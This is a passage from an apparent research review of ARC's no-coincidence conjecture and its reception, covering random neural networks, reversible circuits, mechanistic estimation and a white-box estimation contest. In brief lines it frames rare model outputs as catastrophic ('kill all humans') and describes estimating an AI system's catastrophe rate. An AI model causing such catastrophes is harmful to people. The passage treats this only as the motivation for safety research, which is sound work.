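Readers quickly found the ambiguity in the 99 per cent clause, as a good referee would have, but unlike a referee they could not make ARC fix it. Hilton agreed that De Bona's wording was "a bit more natural", but the statement on ARC's website still uses the original wording. ARC had, however, reworded its matrix problem in 2023 after a reader found a mistake.

No comment in the thread mentions the mistake in ARC's footnote on coNP-hardness. De Bona's second step relies on the claim that the footnote was supposed to prove. The claim is true, so the mistake doesn't invalidate his argument, but a referee who checked the two-line reduction would probably have noticed it. No one in the thread checked whether ARC's weakening of NP = coNP was new, as ARC believed. A referee for a theory conference would have had to consider that question.

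One reader asked how the result would serve its purpose, as referees often do. The reader thought ARC should show that its conjecture implies what ARC wants to know about neural networks, and sketched a version for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Here the surprising property is that a transformer predicts some source of text well on average. V must accept every transformer with this property, given suitable advice, and reject 99 per cent of all transformers. The reader noted that V cannot just test a few inputs, because a transformer could do badly on those and still do well on average.

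But this version is probably too easy. Theorists widely expect that a fast program can generate test inputs good enough to stand in for random ones. If they are right and sampling the text is also fast, V could estimate a transformer's average performance without any advice. This version would then fail in the same way as ARC's first circuit version. The exchange therefore left open how a theorem about reversible circuits would help explain a trained network.

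People could build on each other's ideas more easily on the forum than through refereeing. De Bona's post began as a comment that grew too long, and two of ARC's researchers discussed its assumptions with him in public, whereas a referee's report normally stays private. An open-problem session would have allowed the same kind of discussion with specialists present. The people best placed to say why the conjecture should fail had not put their reasons in writing. No commenter claimed to be one of the professors Neyman had consulted, and N's opinion is recorded only in Westover's paraphrase.

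## Late 2025: Dunbar and Aaronson's paper and Aaronson's talk

The most substantial academic response to the conjecture came in October 2025, when Aaronson and John Dunbar, an undergraduate at the University of Texas at Austin, posted a paper on how to state it for neural networks. Aaronson described the work on 29 October in a remote talk to a workshop of the UK government's AI Security Institute and put the talk on his blog more than a month later. Their earlier draft, *Wide Neural Networks at Initialization can be Random Functions*, was online by August. It proves the same theorem but lacks the formal conjecture that ends the October paper.

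### The question for neural networks

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the result. A network's width is the number of neurons in each layer, and its depth is the number of layers. In a random network, the weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution, roughly as they are in a network before training.

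In Aaronson's version, a network C takes 2n bits and outputs n real numbers. We receive its weights and have to tell two cases apart:

- NO: the weights are random.
- YES: for every one of the 2²ⁿ possible inputs, at least one of the n outputs is positive.

Aaronson suggests thinking of an all-negative output as the "kill all humans" outcome, so a YES network is one that never produces it. The conjecture is that every YES network has short evidence that a polynomial-time verifier will accept, and that the same verifier accepts no evidence for 99 per cent of random networks. As with reversible circuits, it is easy to show that a network is not a YES network, because one input with an all-negative output is enough.

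If the signs of a random network's outputs behave like independent coin tosses, the chance that it satisfies the YES condition is about e^(−2ⁿ), as in the reversible version.

### Networks that ignore their input

That estimate fails if the network gives similar outputs for different inputs, and many random networks do. ReLU, one of the most common activation functions, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. In a random ReLU network, the values produced by any two inputs become more similar from layer to layer, so a deep enough network computes something close to a constant function.

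Suppose a random network has 20 outputs and gives nearly the same answer on every input. The chance that all 20 outputs are negative is about one in a million, so almost every such network satisfies the YES condition. A verifier that accepts every YES network must then accept nearly all random ones, which makes the conjecture false for an uninteresting reason. If the outputs are all negative, running the network once is enough to show that it isn't a YES network.

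ARC had met the same difficulty with ordinary Boolean circuits, whose gates keep merging inputs. Aaronson says Christiano phrased the question in terms of reversible circuits because of the trouble with random networks. Aaronson is happy to think about reversible circuits, but notes that they might differ from machine learning models in important ways. He mentions circuits of Toffoli gates as an example, but the LessWrong reader had already noticed that such circuits never have ARC's property.

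### The theorem

Dunbar and Aaronson worked out which activation functions avoid the problem. Their theorem concerns networks with n neurons in every layer and no biases, which are constants that many networks add to the weighted sums. It also makes these assumptions:

- The squares of each input's entries average 1, and no input in the set under study is a multiple of another.
- The weights have mean 0. Their variance is 1/n in the first layer and 1/(ns) after that, where s is the average of σ(z)², σ is the activation function and z is a standard normal variable.

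This choice of variance keeps the values about the same size from one layer to the next. The theorem is that when n is large, the values before each activation are approximately normal with variance 1. The correlation between a neuron's values on two different inputs falls exponentially with depth if and only if σ is nonlinear and the average of σ(z) is 0. If the average is not 0, the correlation tends to a positive limit.

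In the proof, Dunbar and Aaronson hold the number of layers fixed while the width n grows, then argue that the depth can grow too if n grows fast enough. In a footnote they conjecture that n needs to be exponential in the depth, and in his talk Aaronson stated the theorem for networks "exponentially wider than they are deep". The proof also relies on an approximation from Roberts, Yaida and Hanin's 2022 book *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, which describes a wide random network as a normal distribution plus corrections in powers of 1/n. Dunbar and Aaronson ignore the corrections of order 1/n² and smaller.

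The size of the weights also matters. In his talk, Aaronson gives them variance 1 regardless of the network's width, which simplifies the statement but changes the question. In a network 10,000 neurons wide, the sums in the first layer would be around 100 in magnitude, so adding a small constant to the activation function would make hardly any difference.

### Following two inputs through the layers

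The proof follows one number. Choose two inputs, and let k be the correlation between a neuron's values on them over the random choice of weights. If the inputs consist of 1s and −1s, k in the first layer is 1 minus twice the fraction of entries in which they differ. In a very wide network, the correlation in the next layer depends only on k:

C(k) = (average of σ(z₁)σ(z₂)) / (average of σ(z)²),

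where z₁ and z₂ are standard normal variables with correlation k. Dunbar and Aaronson simplify this by writing σ as a sum of Hermite polynomials. These are the polynomials 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on, and any two of them are uncorrelated when z is normal. The result is a power series,

C(k) = c₀ + c₁k + c₂k² + c₃k³ + …

The coefficients are nonnegative and add up to 1, so each layer replaces k with a weighted average of the powers of k. The constant term c₀ is the square of the average of σ(z), divided by the average of σ(z)².

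If σ averages 0, then c₀ is 0. When k is between 0 and 1, its higher powers are all smaller than k, and a nonlinear σ gives some weight to them, so k shrinks in every layer. Once k is small, the higher powers hardly matter and each layer multiplies k by about c₁, which is less than 1, so the decay is exponential. A negative k above −1 moves towards 0 in a similar way.

If σ does not average 0, then c₀ is positive, and even two uncorrelated inputs become correlated one layer later, so the correlation can never settle at 0. The theorem must exclude linear functions because a function such as σ(z) = 2z averages 0 but has c₁ = 1, so k never changes.

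Nearly identical inputs are the hardest to separate. With 1,000 entries, two inputs that differ in one place start with k = 0.998. For a shifted version of ReLU that averages 0, the gap between k and 1 grows by a factor of at most 1.47 per layer, and k takes about 19 layers to fall below one-half. Doubling the number of entries adds about two layers, so the depth has to grow in proportion to log n for the network to separate every pair.

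### Checking ReLU and the sigmoid

ReLU outputs 0 half the time, and its average is the integral of z·e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) over positive z, which is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The average of its square is 1/2, so c₀ is (1/2π)/(1/2) = 1/π, or about 0.32. Two inputs that start uncorrelated have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.87 after ten, and the correlation approaches 1 as the number of layers grows.

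Subtracting 1/√(2π) from ReLU makes its average 0, so the shifted function qualifies. Aaronson's blog post instead subtracts 1/√π, which is too large by a factor of √2 and leaves an average of about −0.17. The table shows C(k), calculated from the formula, for two inputs that start with a correlation of 0.5, with the variance of the weights adjusted for each function.

| Further layers | ReLU | ReLU − 1/√(2π) | ReLU − 1/√π |
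|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0.29 |

With the blog post's shift, the network doesn't become constant, but its outputs stay noticeably correlated at any depth. The October paper says only that ReLU qualifies "with an additive shift", so the blog post's error does not affect the theorem.

The post also says that "the usual sigmoid function" qualifies. That name usually refers to 1/(1 + e^(−z)), whose values lie between 0 and 1. By symmetry it averages one-half, so it fails the test. It also does worse than ReLU. Its slope is never more than 1/4, so the gap between k and 1 shrinks at least fourfold in every layer, and after ten layers it is less than a millionth of its original size.

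Aaronson probably meant tanh, a stretched sigmoid that runs from −1 to 1 and averages 0. The paper gives tanh as an example, along with suitably shifted versions of ReLU and its smoother variant GeLU. Tanh reduces the correlation slowly, though. When the correlation is near 0, each layer multiplies it by about 0.93, so halving it takes about ten layers, compared with two or three for the correctly shifted ReLU.

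### A conjecture with too few inputs

Dunbar and Aaronson end the October paper with a formal conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs, n neurons in each layer and depth proportional to log n. A network has property P if no input made of 1s and −1s gives an all-negative output. The rest of the conjecture follows ARC's wording, including the 99 per cent clause.

As written, this conjecture is almost certainly false, because P isn't rare. There are only 2ⁿ inputs, compared with 2²ⁿ in Aaronson's talk. Each has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of an all-negative output, so the expected number of such inputs is 1, however large n is. If the outputs were independent, about 37 per cent of random networks would have no such input and would therefore satisfy P. A verifier that accepts all of these networks cannot reject 99 per cent of random networks.

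Correlations between the outputs would not rescue it either. The weights in the last layer are as likely to be positive as negative, so a network is equally likely to miss any of the 2ⁿ patterns of signs. The probability of P is therefore the average fraction of patterns that a random network misses. For this fraction to be below 1 per cent, almost every input would need its own pattern, and nothing in a random network prevents two inputs from sharing one.

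The mistake is easy to fix, either by going back to 2n input bits or by looking at the signs of only half the outputs. Aaronson's informal version also has a smaller problem. If the input bits are 0s and 1s and a tanh network has no biases, the all-zeros input gives an all-zeros output, which has no positive entry, so there are no YES networks. Using input bits of 1 and −1 instead avoids this.

A harder problem is that P depends on all n outputs together, but the theorem's approximation is good only for a few outputs at a time. For two inputs whose correlation has fallen to 0, we can multiply the two values at each output neuron and add the n products. If all the values were independent standard normal variables, this sum would have variance n. In a network whose last hidden layer also has n neurons, the variance is at least about 2n, because a chance resemblance between the two inputs in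 that layer affects every output at once. Making the network wider doesn't help if the number of outputs grows with it. The corrections that the paper labels as order 1/n include sums over all pairs of neurons, and these sums are not small.

This does not change which activation functions pass the test, which can be decided from a single neuron. But it means the theorem does not prove that P is rare, even after the repair. The theorem also covers a fixed set of inputs, while P concerns exponentially many. A tanh network without biases maps −x to the negative of its output on x, so half of the outputs in the conjecture determine the other half.

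Dunbar and Aaronson acknowledge part of this difficulty. They write that their results give only polynomially small dependence between outputs, whereas Gay and colleagues proved exponentially small dependence for random reversible circuits of polynomial size. They suggest that a network might have to be exponentially wide to match that. Their networks are closer than reversible circuits to the ones people train, but theorists who want a well-behaved random object still have good reason to prefer the circuits.

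The paper leaves the no-coincidence conjecture open for both circuits and networks. Aaronson said in his talk that he and Dunbar had not managed to answer Christiano's question and had only established "the prerequisites for properly asking" it about random networks.

Two searches of arXiv and three of the web on 4 December 2026 found one later paper that cites Dunbar and Aaronson's, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Wu and colleagues listed it in May 2026 as a preprint, without a conference or journal. Their paper also studies wide random networks, but it estimates a network's average output, a problem that ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares to the base case of a proof by induction. The searches did not cover a citation index, so they could have missed other citations. Dunbar and Aaronson had hoped that their version of the conjecture would inspire follow-up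 work, but the searches found no attempt to prove or refute it.

### Why Aaronson doubts the conjecture

In the paper, Dunbar and Aaronson call themselves agnostic about whether the neural-network conjecture is true, but in the talk Aaronson said he was sceptical. He thinks that when a network satisfies the YES condition, the default might be that it does so for "some totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". Neyman had reported similar disbelief among theorists, but did not name them or give their arguments.

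The counting argument for reversible circuits also applies to these networks. With 40 inputs, ten layers of 20 neurons and 32 bits for each weight, there are fewer than 2^141,000 networks, far too few to expect even one to satisfy the YES condition by chance. Aaronson can agree with ARC that any YES network has a reason for being one and still object, because he doubts that the reason can always be written down in a form that a fast program could check.

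This counting argument works only if the weights have limited precision, which the paper's conjecture does not specify. With unlimited precision, there are infinitely many networks, and it is unclear what it means for a verifier to run in time polynomial in the size of C.

Aaronson is right only if some networks are safe but have no short, checkable evidence of their safety. Scrambling an obviously safe network does not produce such a network, because the advice string can reveal how the scrambling was done. Aaronson offers no example of a reason that nobody could convey, and ARC has published no verifier, so both sides still rely on intuition. He likes the question because either answer would bear on the prospects for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its weights.

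Dunbar and Aaronson write in their draft that if the conjecture is true and someone finds an accurate verifier, that would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure in a network. If it is false, they write, obfuscated circuits can arise naturally and we should expect to find them inside AI models. That last step is weaker than it sounds, because the conjecture fails if every verifier misses some YES networks, and these could be far too rare for training ever to find. Training could also favour or avoid obfuscated networks for reasons unrelated to how common they are among random networks.

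### A short digest of training

Aaronson then turned to a newer question he had learned from Neyman. People who try to explain a trained network usually study only its final weights. Neyman wanted to know how much it would help to also have the training data and the whole history of training, and whether a short summary would be enough.

In the abstract version, f is a polynomial-time function that turns m bits into n bits, where m might be n². The string x stands for the training data and all the random choices made in training, and f(x) is the trained model. Some properties of the model depend only on f(x) but may be easy to compute only with access to x. The question is whether there is an efficiently computable digest g(x), of O(n) bits, from which all those properties are easy to compute. If n is a million and m is n², x has a trillion bits and the digest may have only a few million.

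Aaronson proposed a counterexample based on RSA, a widely used encryption method. Let N be the product of two large primes p and q, and let f(x) be the remainder when bˣ is divided by N, for a fixed b. The properties are the remainders when cˣ is divided by N, for other numbers c that share no factor with N. Anyone with x can compute these quickly by repeated squaring. The remainder when x is divided by (p − 1)(q − 1) is a short digest that works for every c.

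For example, let N be 15 and b be 2. Divided by 15, the powers of 2 leave remainders 2, 4, 8 and 1, and then repeat. If x is 1,234,567, the digest is 7, the remainder when x is divided by 2 × 4 = 8. Then 2⁷ leaves a remainder of 8, the same as 2ˣ. If b is 7 instead, 7⁷ and 7ˣ both leave 13.

The example also shows that Aaronson's statement needs a small correction. He takes b to be a generator, meaning that every number that shares no factor with N is a power of b modulo N. No such b exists when N is the product of two different odd primes. For example, eight numbers modulo 15 share no factor with 15, but none of them has more than four different powers. It is enough to choose b with as many different powers as possible, because bˣ then determines cˣ for every c.

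The digest is hard to compute without knowing p and q. Anyone who could compute it for a long x could break RSA, because subtracting the digest from x gives a multiple of (p − 1)(q − 1), which is enough to factor N quickly. Some other digest might still exist, and Aaronson said only that it is "totally unclear" how to find one without factoring N. The example would not work against a quantum computer, which could factor N.

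Readers tried to improve on this in the comments. One passed on a suggestion from GPT-5 to hide x behind a one-way function f and use hard-core bits, which are bits of x that are difficult to predict from f(x). Aaronson replied that the properties must depend only on the trained model, and that the hard-core bits of an arbitrary x don't. One of his students had suggested making x the output of a pseudorandom function, but then x is no longer uniformly random. Aaronson could not build an example even from Diffie–Hellman, a close relative of RSA. The obvious version works modulo a single prime p, so anyone can compute the digest using the fact that exponents repeat every p − 1 steps.

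In a comment on the blog, Geoffroy Couteau proposed an example meant to resist quantum computers. It uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets people compute with encrypted data without decrypting it. Training starts with a public encryption of a secret key K. From this and x, anyone can compute f(x), which is an encryption of the pair (K, H(K, x)), where H is a hash function that compresses its input to a short string. The unencrypted pair would be a perfect short digest, but finding it would mean breaking the encryption.

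Aaronson liked the idea but asked where the encrypted key came from. Somebody must have known K and kept it secret, and he saw no reason a record of the whole training process would leave out that step. He suggested picking N at random in the RSA example, so that nobody ever knew its factors. That would need some adjustment, since a random number is rarely the product of just two large primes.

The secret key causes another problem, which neither of them raised. Neyman's question is about properties that are easy to compute from x. But someone who has x and only an encrypted copy of K cannot compute H(K, x) in the clear, so even the full training record doesn't help. Couteau's example seems to work only if one person makes the digest without knowing K and another, who knows K, uses it later.

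## 2026: newer questions and academic work on random reversible circuits

### Estimating an average without sampling

By the time Aaronson gave his talk, ARC had refocused its research on a problem with a clearer measure of success. The problem is to estimate the average output of a circuit or neural network over random inputs. The usual method is to run it on a sample of inputs and average the results. ARC wants an algorithm that estimates the average from the structure of the circuit or network and is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation.

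ARC's *Competing with sampling* includes a small example. The circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) outputs 1 only if all three bits are 1, so its average output is 1/8. An estimator that treats the two inner gates as independent multiplies 1/4 by 1/4 and gets 1/16. Sampling is noisy but unbiased. Its mean squared error equals this estimator's at 28 samples and is lower with more. An estimator that accounts for both inner gates using x₂ can give the exact answer without running the circuit.

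Some circuits have no structure that an estimator can use. Suppose a circuit depends on only ten of its input bits and, by chance, outputs 1 on 49 per cent of their 1,024 possible settings. An estimator can detect the difference from 50 per cent only by running the circuit. With 512 runs, it can check half the settings and assume that the rest split evenly. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. Because of cases like this, ARC requires only that its algorithms match sampling in general, but it hopes they will do far better on highly structured networks.

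The hope matters most for rare events. Suppose an AI system causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find an example. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately with about a million runs and multiply the results. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably low.

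The matching sampling principle generalizes the claim. For every network architecture there should be an estimator, and for every choice of the network's parameters an explanation π, about as long as the parameters. In about the time sampling takes for N runs, the estimator must achieve a squared error of at most the output's variance divided by N. An explanation could meet this requirement by simply stating the average, so ARC lets the output depend on a second input, c, and asks for the average over x for a randomly chosen c. If c has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ different averages, too many for π to list.

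π has an easier job here than the advice string in the no-coincidence conjecture. V has to reject nearly all random circuits whatever string it receives, so it cannot take the string on trust. ARC lets the estimator believe π, even if π only asserts that somebody picked the network for being unusually unlucky. An estimator that had to check its advice would need more time, by a factor of the length of the network's description, and ARC does not expect that to be affordable.

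The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Suppose π suggests that a circuit's average output is 0, and the estimator then runs the circuit on 100 of the 2ⁿ inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would answer 1, but ARC thinks the estimator should answer 100/2ⁿ, because the estimator has no explanation that covers the other inputs. As a rough test, ARC suggests asking whether an algorithm avoids random sampling, but admits this isn't entirely correct.

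Theorists can study particular cases without settling the definition. By late 2025, ARC believed it had matched sampling for several random problems, including estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random formula and the permanent of a matrix whose entries are randomly 1 or −1. A 2026 post on ARC's website treats such problems together as averages of random products. Random recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, remain unsolved. They can carry out any computation, so ARC thinks solving them could be major progress towards the general principle.

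### Random networks

In May 2026 Wu and colleagues published an algorithm for networks with random weights. Given the weights of one network, the algorithm estimates that network's average output over inputs, whereas Dunbar and Aaronson fixed the inputs and averaged over the weights.

The method, cumulant propagation, comes from ARC's 2022 paper. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. First-order cumulants are means, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a normal distribution. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's, ignoring all orders above some limit K.

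A naive version of this fails because a neuron's variance does not shrink as the network gets wider, and neither do the errors from cutting off terms in which the same neuron appears repeatedly. The covariance of two different neurons, by contrast, is typically about 1/√n in a network of width n, so its powers soon become negligible. Wu and colleagues calculate the repeated-neuron terms more carefully. When they removed both this correction and a smaller one for odd K, the error stopped falling as the width grew.

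The main theorem is that the new algorithm reaches a squared error of ε² in time proportional to n/ε², where n is the network's width, while sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². For a width of 1,000 and a squared error of one millionth, sampling needs about 10¹² multiplications per layer, and the new bound is a constant times 10⁹. The theorem requires a fixed depth, polynomial activation functions and a squared error no larger than about 1/n².

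In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the algorithm's advantage over sampling shrank with depth. The best versions needed about a thousandth of the computation that sampling did with two hidden layers, and between a tenth and a hundredth with four. With eight layers, they began to do worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants. The algorithm was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples, its relative error was below 30 per cent for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, which a sample of that size would almost never contain. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but ARC's code spends most of its running time on other steps, which the authors expect to be able to speed up.

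Academics had worked on similar methods for their own reasons. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Fischer and colleagues applied cumulants to neural networks in 2022, though mostly up to second order, and that related formulas go back at least to 1999. ARC adds the higher orders and the comparison with sampling. The overlap suggests that this problem is easier for machine learning researchers to recognise than a heuristic estimator was, though it doesn't count as academics taking up ARC's problem.

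### A contest that samplers led

ARC then turned the problem into an open contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Contestants write a program that reads a random network's weights and estimates its average output within a fixed limit on arithmetic. ARC allowed any method, including sampling, though it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. It also encouraged contestants to use language models. AIcrowd, the contest's host, planned a separate $20,000 prize for the entry that did most to advance ARC's research agenda.

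The warm-up round used networks with eight hidden layers, and its leading entries appeared to combine ARC's method with learned corrections. Phase 1, which had $50,000 in prizes, used networks with 32 hidden layers of width 256. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best Phase 1 methods tended to be variations of sampling.

This fits Wu and colleagues' conjecture that their algorithm's error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ for a network with L hidden layers. In Phase 1, L/n was 1/8, so each further order of cumulants would improve the bound by a factor of only eight, ignoring the constant, which also changes with K. The organisers chose 16 layers of width 1,024 for Phase 2, which carries $100,000 in prizes and has a deadline of 17 October 2026. This reduces L/n to 1/64, and they said they wanted to make methods like ARC's more competitive.

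*A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey compiled with the help of a language model, describes what entrants tried. The advantage of ARC's third-order method reportedly shrank with depth, from 46-fold at four layers to 1.3-fold at 32. Two teams independently used the fact that doubling the input to one of these networks doubles its output, so only the input's direction needs averaging. Both replaced random directions with the same carefully balanced set of 66,048. Another team more than halved a sampler's error by correcting it with calculations about the sixth layer.

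The balanced directions method shows why "mechanistic" needs a definition. It uses no random sampling, so it passes ARC's rough test, but it still runs the network on particular inputs and assumes they represent the rest.

The survey covers only published write-ups, and the leading teams had published nothing. One contestant scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all undocumented. The results don't contradict ARC's theorem, which applies when the depth is fixed and the width grows. They are still the clearest outside response to any of ARC's newer questions. They leave open whether a mechanistic method can match sampling at large depth, which Wu and colleagues had already listed as unsolved.

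### Random reversible circuits in cryptography

The academic study of random reversible circuits, the objects in the no-coincidence conjecture, began with Gowers in 1996, long before ARC borrowed his principle. *Towards general-purpose program obfuscation via local mixing* (Canetti, Chamon and colleagues, 2024) summarises his result. If a random circuit has enough gates, its outputs on any t inputs are distributed almost exactly as if they came from a random permutation. For n wires and an error of ε, Gowers needed about n³t³ log(1/ε) gates. Hoory, Brodsky and others later reduced this to about n³t² + n²t log(1/ε).

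These bounds are relevant to ARC's conjecture, which requires property P to be rare. Proving that it is rare only requires considering two outputs at a time, so t can be 2. But the proof involves summing errors over about 2⁴ⁿ pairs of inputs, so ε has to be exponentially small, which makes log(1/ε) proportional to n. Gowers's bound then requires about n⁴ gates and the later one about n³. ARC's suggested circuits have n² layers of n gates, which is also n³ gates. However, these counts match only up to a constant factor, and the older theorems add gates one at a time rather than in layers, so they don't quite prove what ARC needs. Dunbar and Aaronson relied instead on the 2025 theorem by Gay and colleagues.

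All these theorems concern someone who sees only inputs and outputs. Gowers's paper also suggests that, for a suitable polynomial number of gates, no efficient algorithm can distinguish a random reversible circuit from a random permutation by querying it. ARC's verifier has more information because it reads the gates. Canetti and colleagues study how much someone could learn from reading the gates, and hope it is very little.

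Their central assumption, split-circuit pseudorandomness, works as follows:

1. Take any reversible circuit and cut it into two parts.
2. Add a random circuit R to the end of the first part, and the reverse of R to the start of the second. The two additions cancel, so the whole still computes the same function.
3. Replace each part with a much longer circuit, chosen at random from all those of a given length that compute the same function as that part.

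The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the result from a single random long circuit that computes the original function. Canetti and colleagues show how to obfuscate any circuit, given this assumption and a weaker tool that disguises short random circuits. They also propose candidates for the weaker tool, which make many small random changes to a circuit, each preserving its function. Their security is unproven. The assumption may be impossible to refute efficiently even if it is false, because nobody knows how to pick the random equivalent circuits in step 3.

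In *How to Encrypt with Random Reversible Circuits*, Canetti, Luo and Zhang (2026) use the same assumption for public-key encryption. The public key is an obfuscated cipher. To encrypt a message, the sender adds a short random string and runs the obfuscated circuit on both. They prove that the scheme is secure even against an attacker who can have other messages decrypted, provided the obfuscation is secure and the cipher belongs to a suitable class. Under the split-circuit assumption, random reversible circuits belong to that class. The paper revises part of one published at CRYPTO 2026, a leading cryptography conference.

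Neither paper is evidence of interest in ARC's problem. The first came out before ARC published the conjecture, and the abstract of the second mentions neither ARC nor the conjecture. But the authors know a great deal about the circuits ARC asks about. Their aim is almost the opposite of ARC's, since they want to hide a circuit's structure and ARC conjectures that a certain kind of structure always leaves evidence.

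### Disguised circuits and demi-bits

Both could be right. A circuit could apply a secret scrambling, flip the last bit, and then apply a second secret scrambling, where neither scrambling moves a string into or out of the set of strings that end in n zeros. The flip moves every string in that set out of it, and the second scrambling cannot bring any back, so the circuit has P. If the scramblings are pseudorandom, running the circuit on a few inputs reveals nothing unusual, and a good obfuscator might hide the scramblings from anyone who reads the gates.

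If such circuits are indistinguishable from random ones, no efficient algorithm can do V's job without advice. That would refute a stronger conjecture that Aaronson mentions, in which V needs no advice, but not ARC's, because the advice string can again reveal how the circuit was made. Here the string can be the seed of the program that generates the circuits. The seed contains the secret keys and all the obfuscator's random choices, so V can rerun the program and compare its output with the given circuit.

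V still needs other evidence for circuits with P that this program never produces. But nobody can refute ARC's conjecture with circuits that a known program generates efficiently, however well the program disguises them. This makes cryptography less useful against the conjecture, because most cryptographic assumptions concern objects that somebody can generate.

Proof complexity, the study of how long proofs must be, has assumptions that look more suitable because they concern tests that receive evidence. *Failure of the strong feasible disjunction property* (Krajíček, 2026) discusses one of them, the demi-bit conjecture, which Steven Rudich proposed in 1997. It concerns a generator that stretches n bits to n + 1, so at least half of the longer strings are not outputs. A test receives a string and some evidence, and must reject every output of the generator whatever the evidence. Rudich conjectured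 that for some generator, any such test that accepts even a small share of all strings must have size at least 2 to some fixed power of n.

Krajíček does not mention ARC, and neither the argument about seeds nor the following comparison comes from his paper.

| | Must accept | Must reject | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test against demi-bits | A small share of all strings | Every output of the generator | No small test exists |
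| ARC's verifier | Every circuit with P | 99 per cent of random circuits | A fast verifier exists |

The first test has to certify that a string is not an output of the generator, whereas ARC's has to recognise circuits that have P. A seed proves that a string is an output, but it is hard to show that a string has no seed. For circuits, the hard part is finding evidence that P holds, since one input is enough to show that it fails. A demi-bit generator therefore cannot supply counterexamples to ARC's conjecture, and circuits with P cannot serve as the outputs of a demi-bit generator.

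The demi-bit conjecture does have one consequence for ARC. Rahul Ilango proved in 2025 that it implies there is a generator for which every proof system needs long proofs that a string is not an output. Krajíček gives a simplified version of the argument. If the demi-bit conjecture holds, there is a generator for which only a tiny fraction of strings have short proofs of this kind. Ilango removes these exceptions by building a new generator that can apply any one of n random shifts to the old generator's output, where each shift flips a fixed set of bits. A short proof that a string is not an output of the new generator would give short proofs that none of the string's n shifted copies is an output of the old one.

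Suppose n is 100, the strings have 108 bits, and one string in a thousand is an exception. The chance that all 100 shifted copies of a given string are exceptions is 1 in 10³⁰⁰. There are only about 3 × 10³² strings, so almost any choice of shifts works for all of them at once. De Bona wanted something similar when he tried to strengthen ARC's 99 per cent clause, but he had no operation on circuits as convenient as flipping bits.

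Ilango's theorem implies that if demi-bits exist, NP and coNP are different. ARC's conjecture could still be true in that case, but the only situation in which it is known to follow, given that P is rare, is when NP and coNP are equal.

The random equivalent circuits in the split-circuit assumption are a more natural place to look for a counterexample to ARC's conjecture. One would start with the disguised circuit above and choose, at random, a much longer circuit that computes the same function. Nobody knows an efficient way to make that choice, so there may be no seed to reveal, and the shortest proof that the two circuits are equivalent might be exponentially long. If V had no other evidence, the conjecture would fail. Canetti and colleagues assume only that such circuits fool efficient algorithms without evidence, so a refutation would need a stronger assumption. Krajíček warns against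 calling any assumption about the limits of large circuits plausible, since we know essentially nothing about their power. He would call such assumptions "consistent" with present knowledge, and notes that two contradictory ones can both be consistent.

### Papers that cite the conjecture

Brief searches in 2026 for papers that cite the no-coincidence conjecture found only Dunbar and Aaronson's. The searches were too limited to rule out others on arXiv, ECCC or the IACR archive. Searching titles and abstracts misses papers that mention the conjecture only in their references. Authors might also call it a conjecture or a principle, and credit it to Christiano, Neyman or ARC, so a search for one wording could miss some papers.

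Reference lists are a better guide where available. Krajíček's list has 18 entries, none by ARC. Wu and colleagues cite ARC's post about sampling, but not the post in which Neyman stated the conjecture.

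## Venues, funding and credit

### Who gets credit for the conjecture

The one academic paper known to cite the no-coincidence conjecture credits it generously. In their August 2025 draft, Dunbar and Aaronson mentioned "the computational no-coincidence conjecture" in the abstract without attributing it to anyone. By October they had put the conjecture in the title and attributed it to ARC in the abstract. The introduction cites "Neyman (2025)", and the reference list gives the title and web address of Neyman's post.

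In his talk, Aaronson credited Christiano instead, who he said had raised the question "a couple years ago". That fits ARC's history, since it arrived at reversible circuits in 2023. In its post, ARC refers throughout to "our conjecture" and doesn't say who came up with it. Aaronson credits Neyman with the question about a digest of training, so he presumably credits Christiano with the conjecture because he believes the idea was Christiano's. Neyman may still miss out on credit for the digest question, because most theorists will have met it on Aaronson's blog and anyone who solves it will probably cite the blog.

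Gowers has lost some credit too. His principle gave the conjecture its name, but Dunbar and Aaronson do not list him in their references. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of research problems from the UK government's AI Security Institute, quotes his principle almost word for word and cites only Neyman. Gowers had published in a journal, so formal publication does not guarantee credit either, since people tend to cite whoever wrote the version they are using.

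Alphabetical author order spreads credit for joint papers unevenly, because Christiano comes before Hilton, Lecomte, Lincoln, Neyman and Xu. UK AISI therefore cites both the 2022 paper on heuristic estimators and the backdoor paper as "Christiano et al.". Neyman's solo post is one of the few works whose short citation names him.

ARC said in advance how it would share credit for solutions to the matrix problems. Solvers were welcome to publish on their own. If they didn't, and the result became a significant part of a paper, ARC would invite them to be co-authors. ARC expected a correct solution to be about as easy to verify as a STOC paper.

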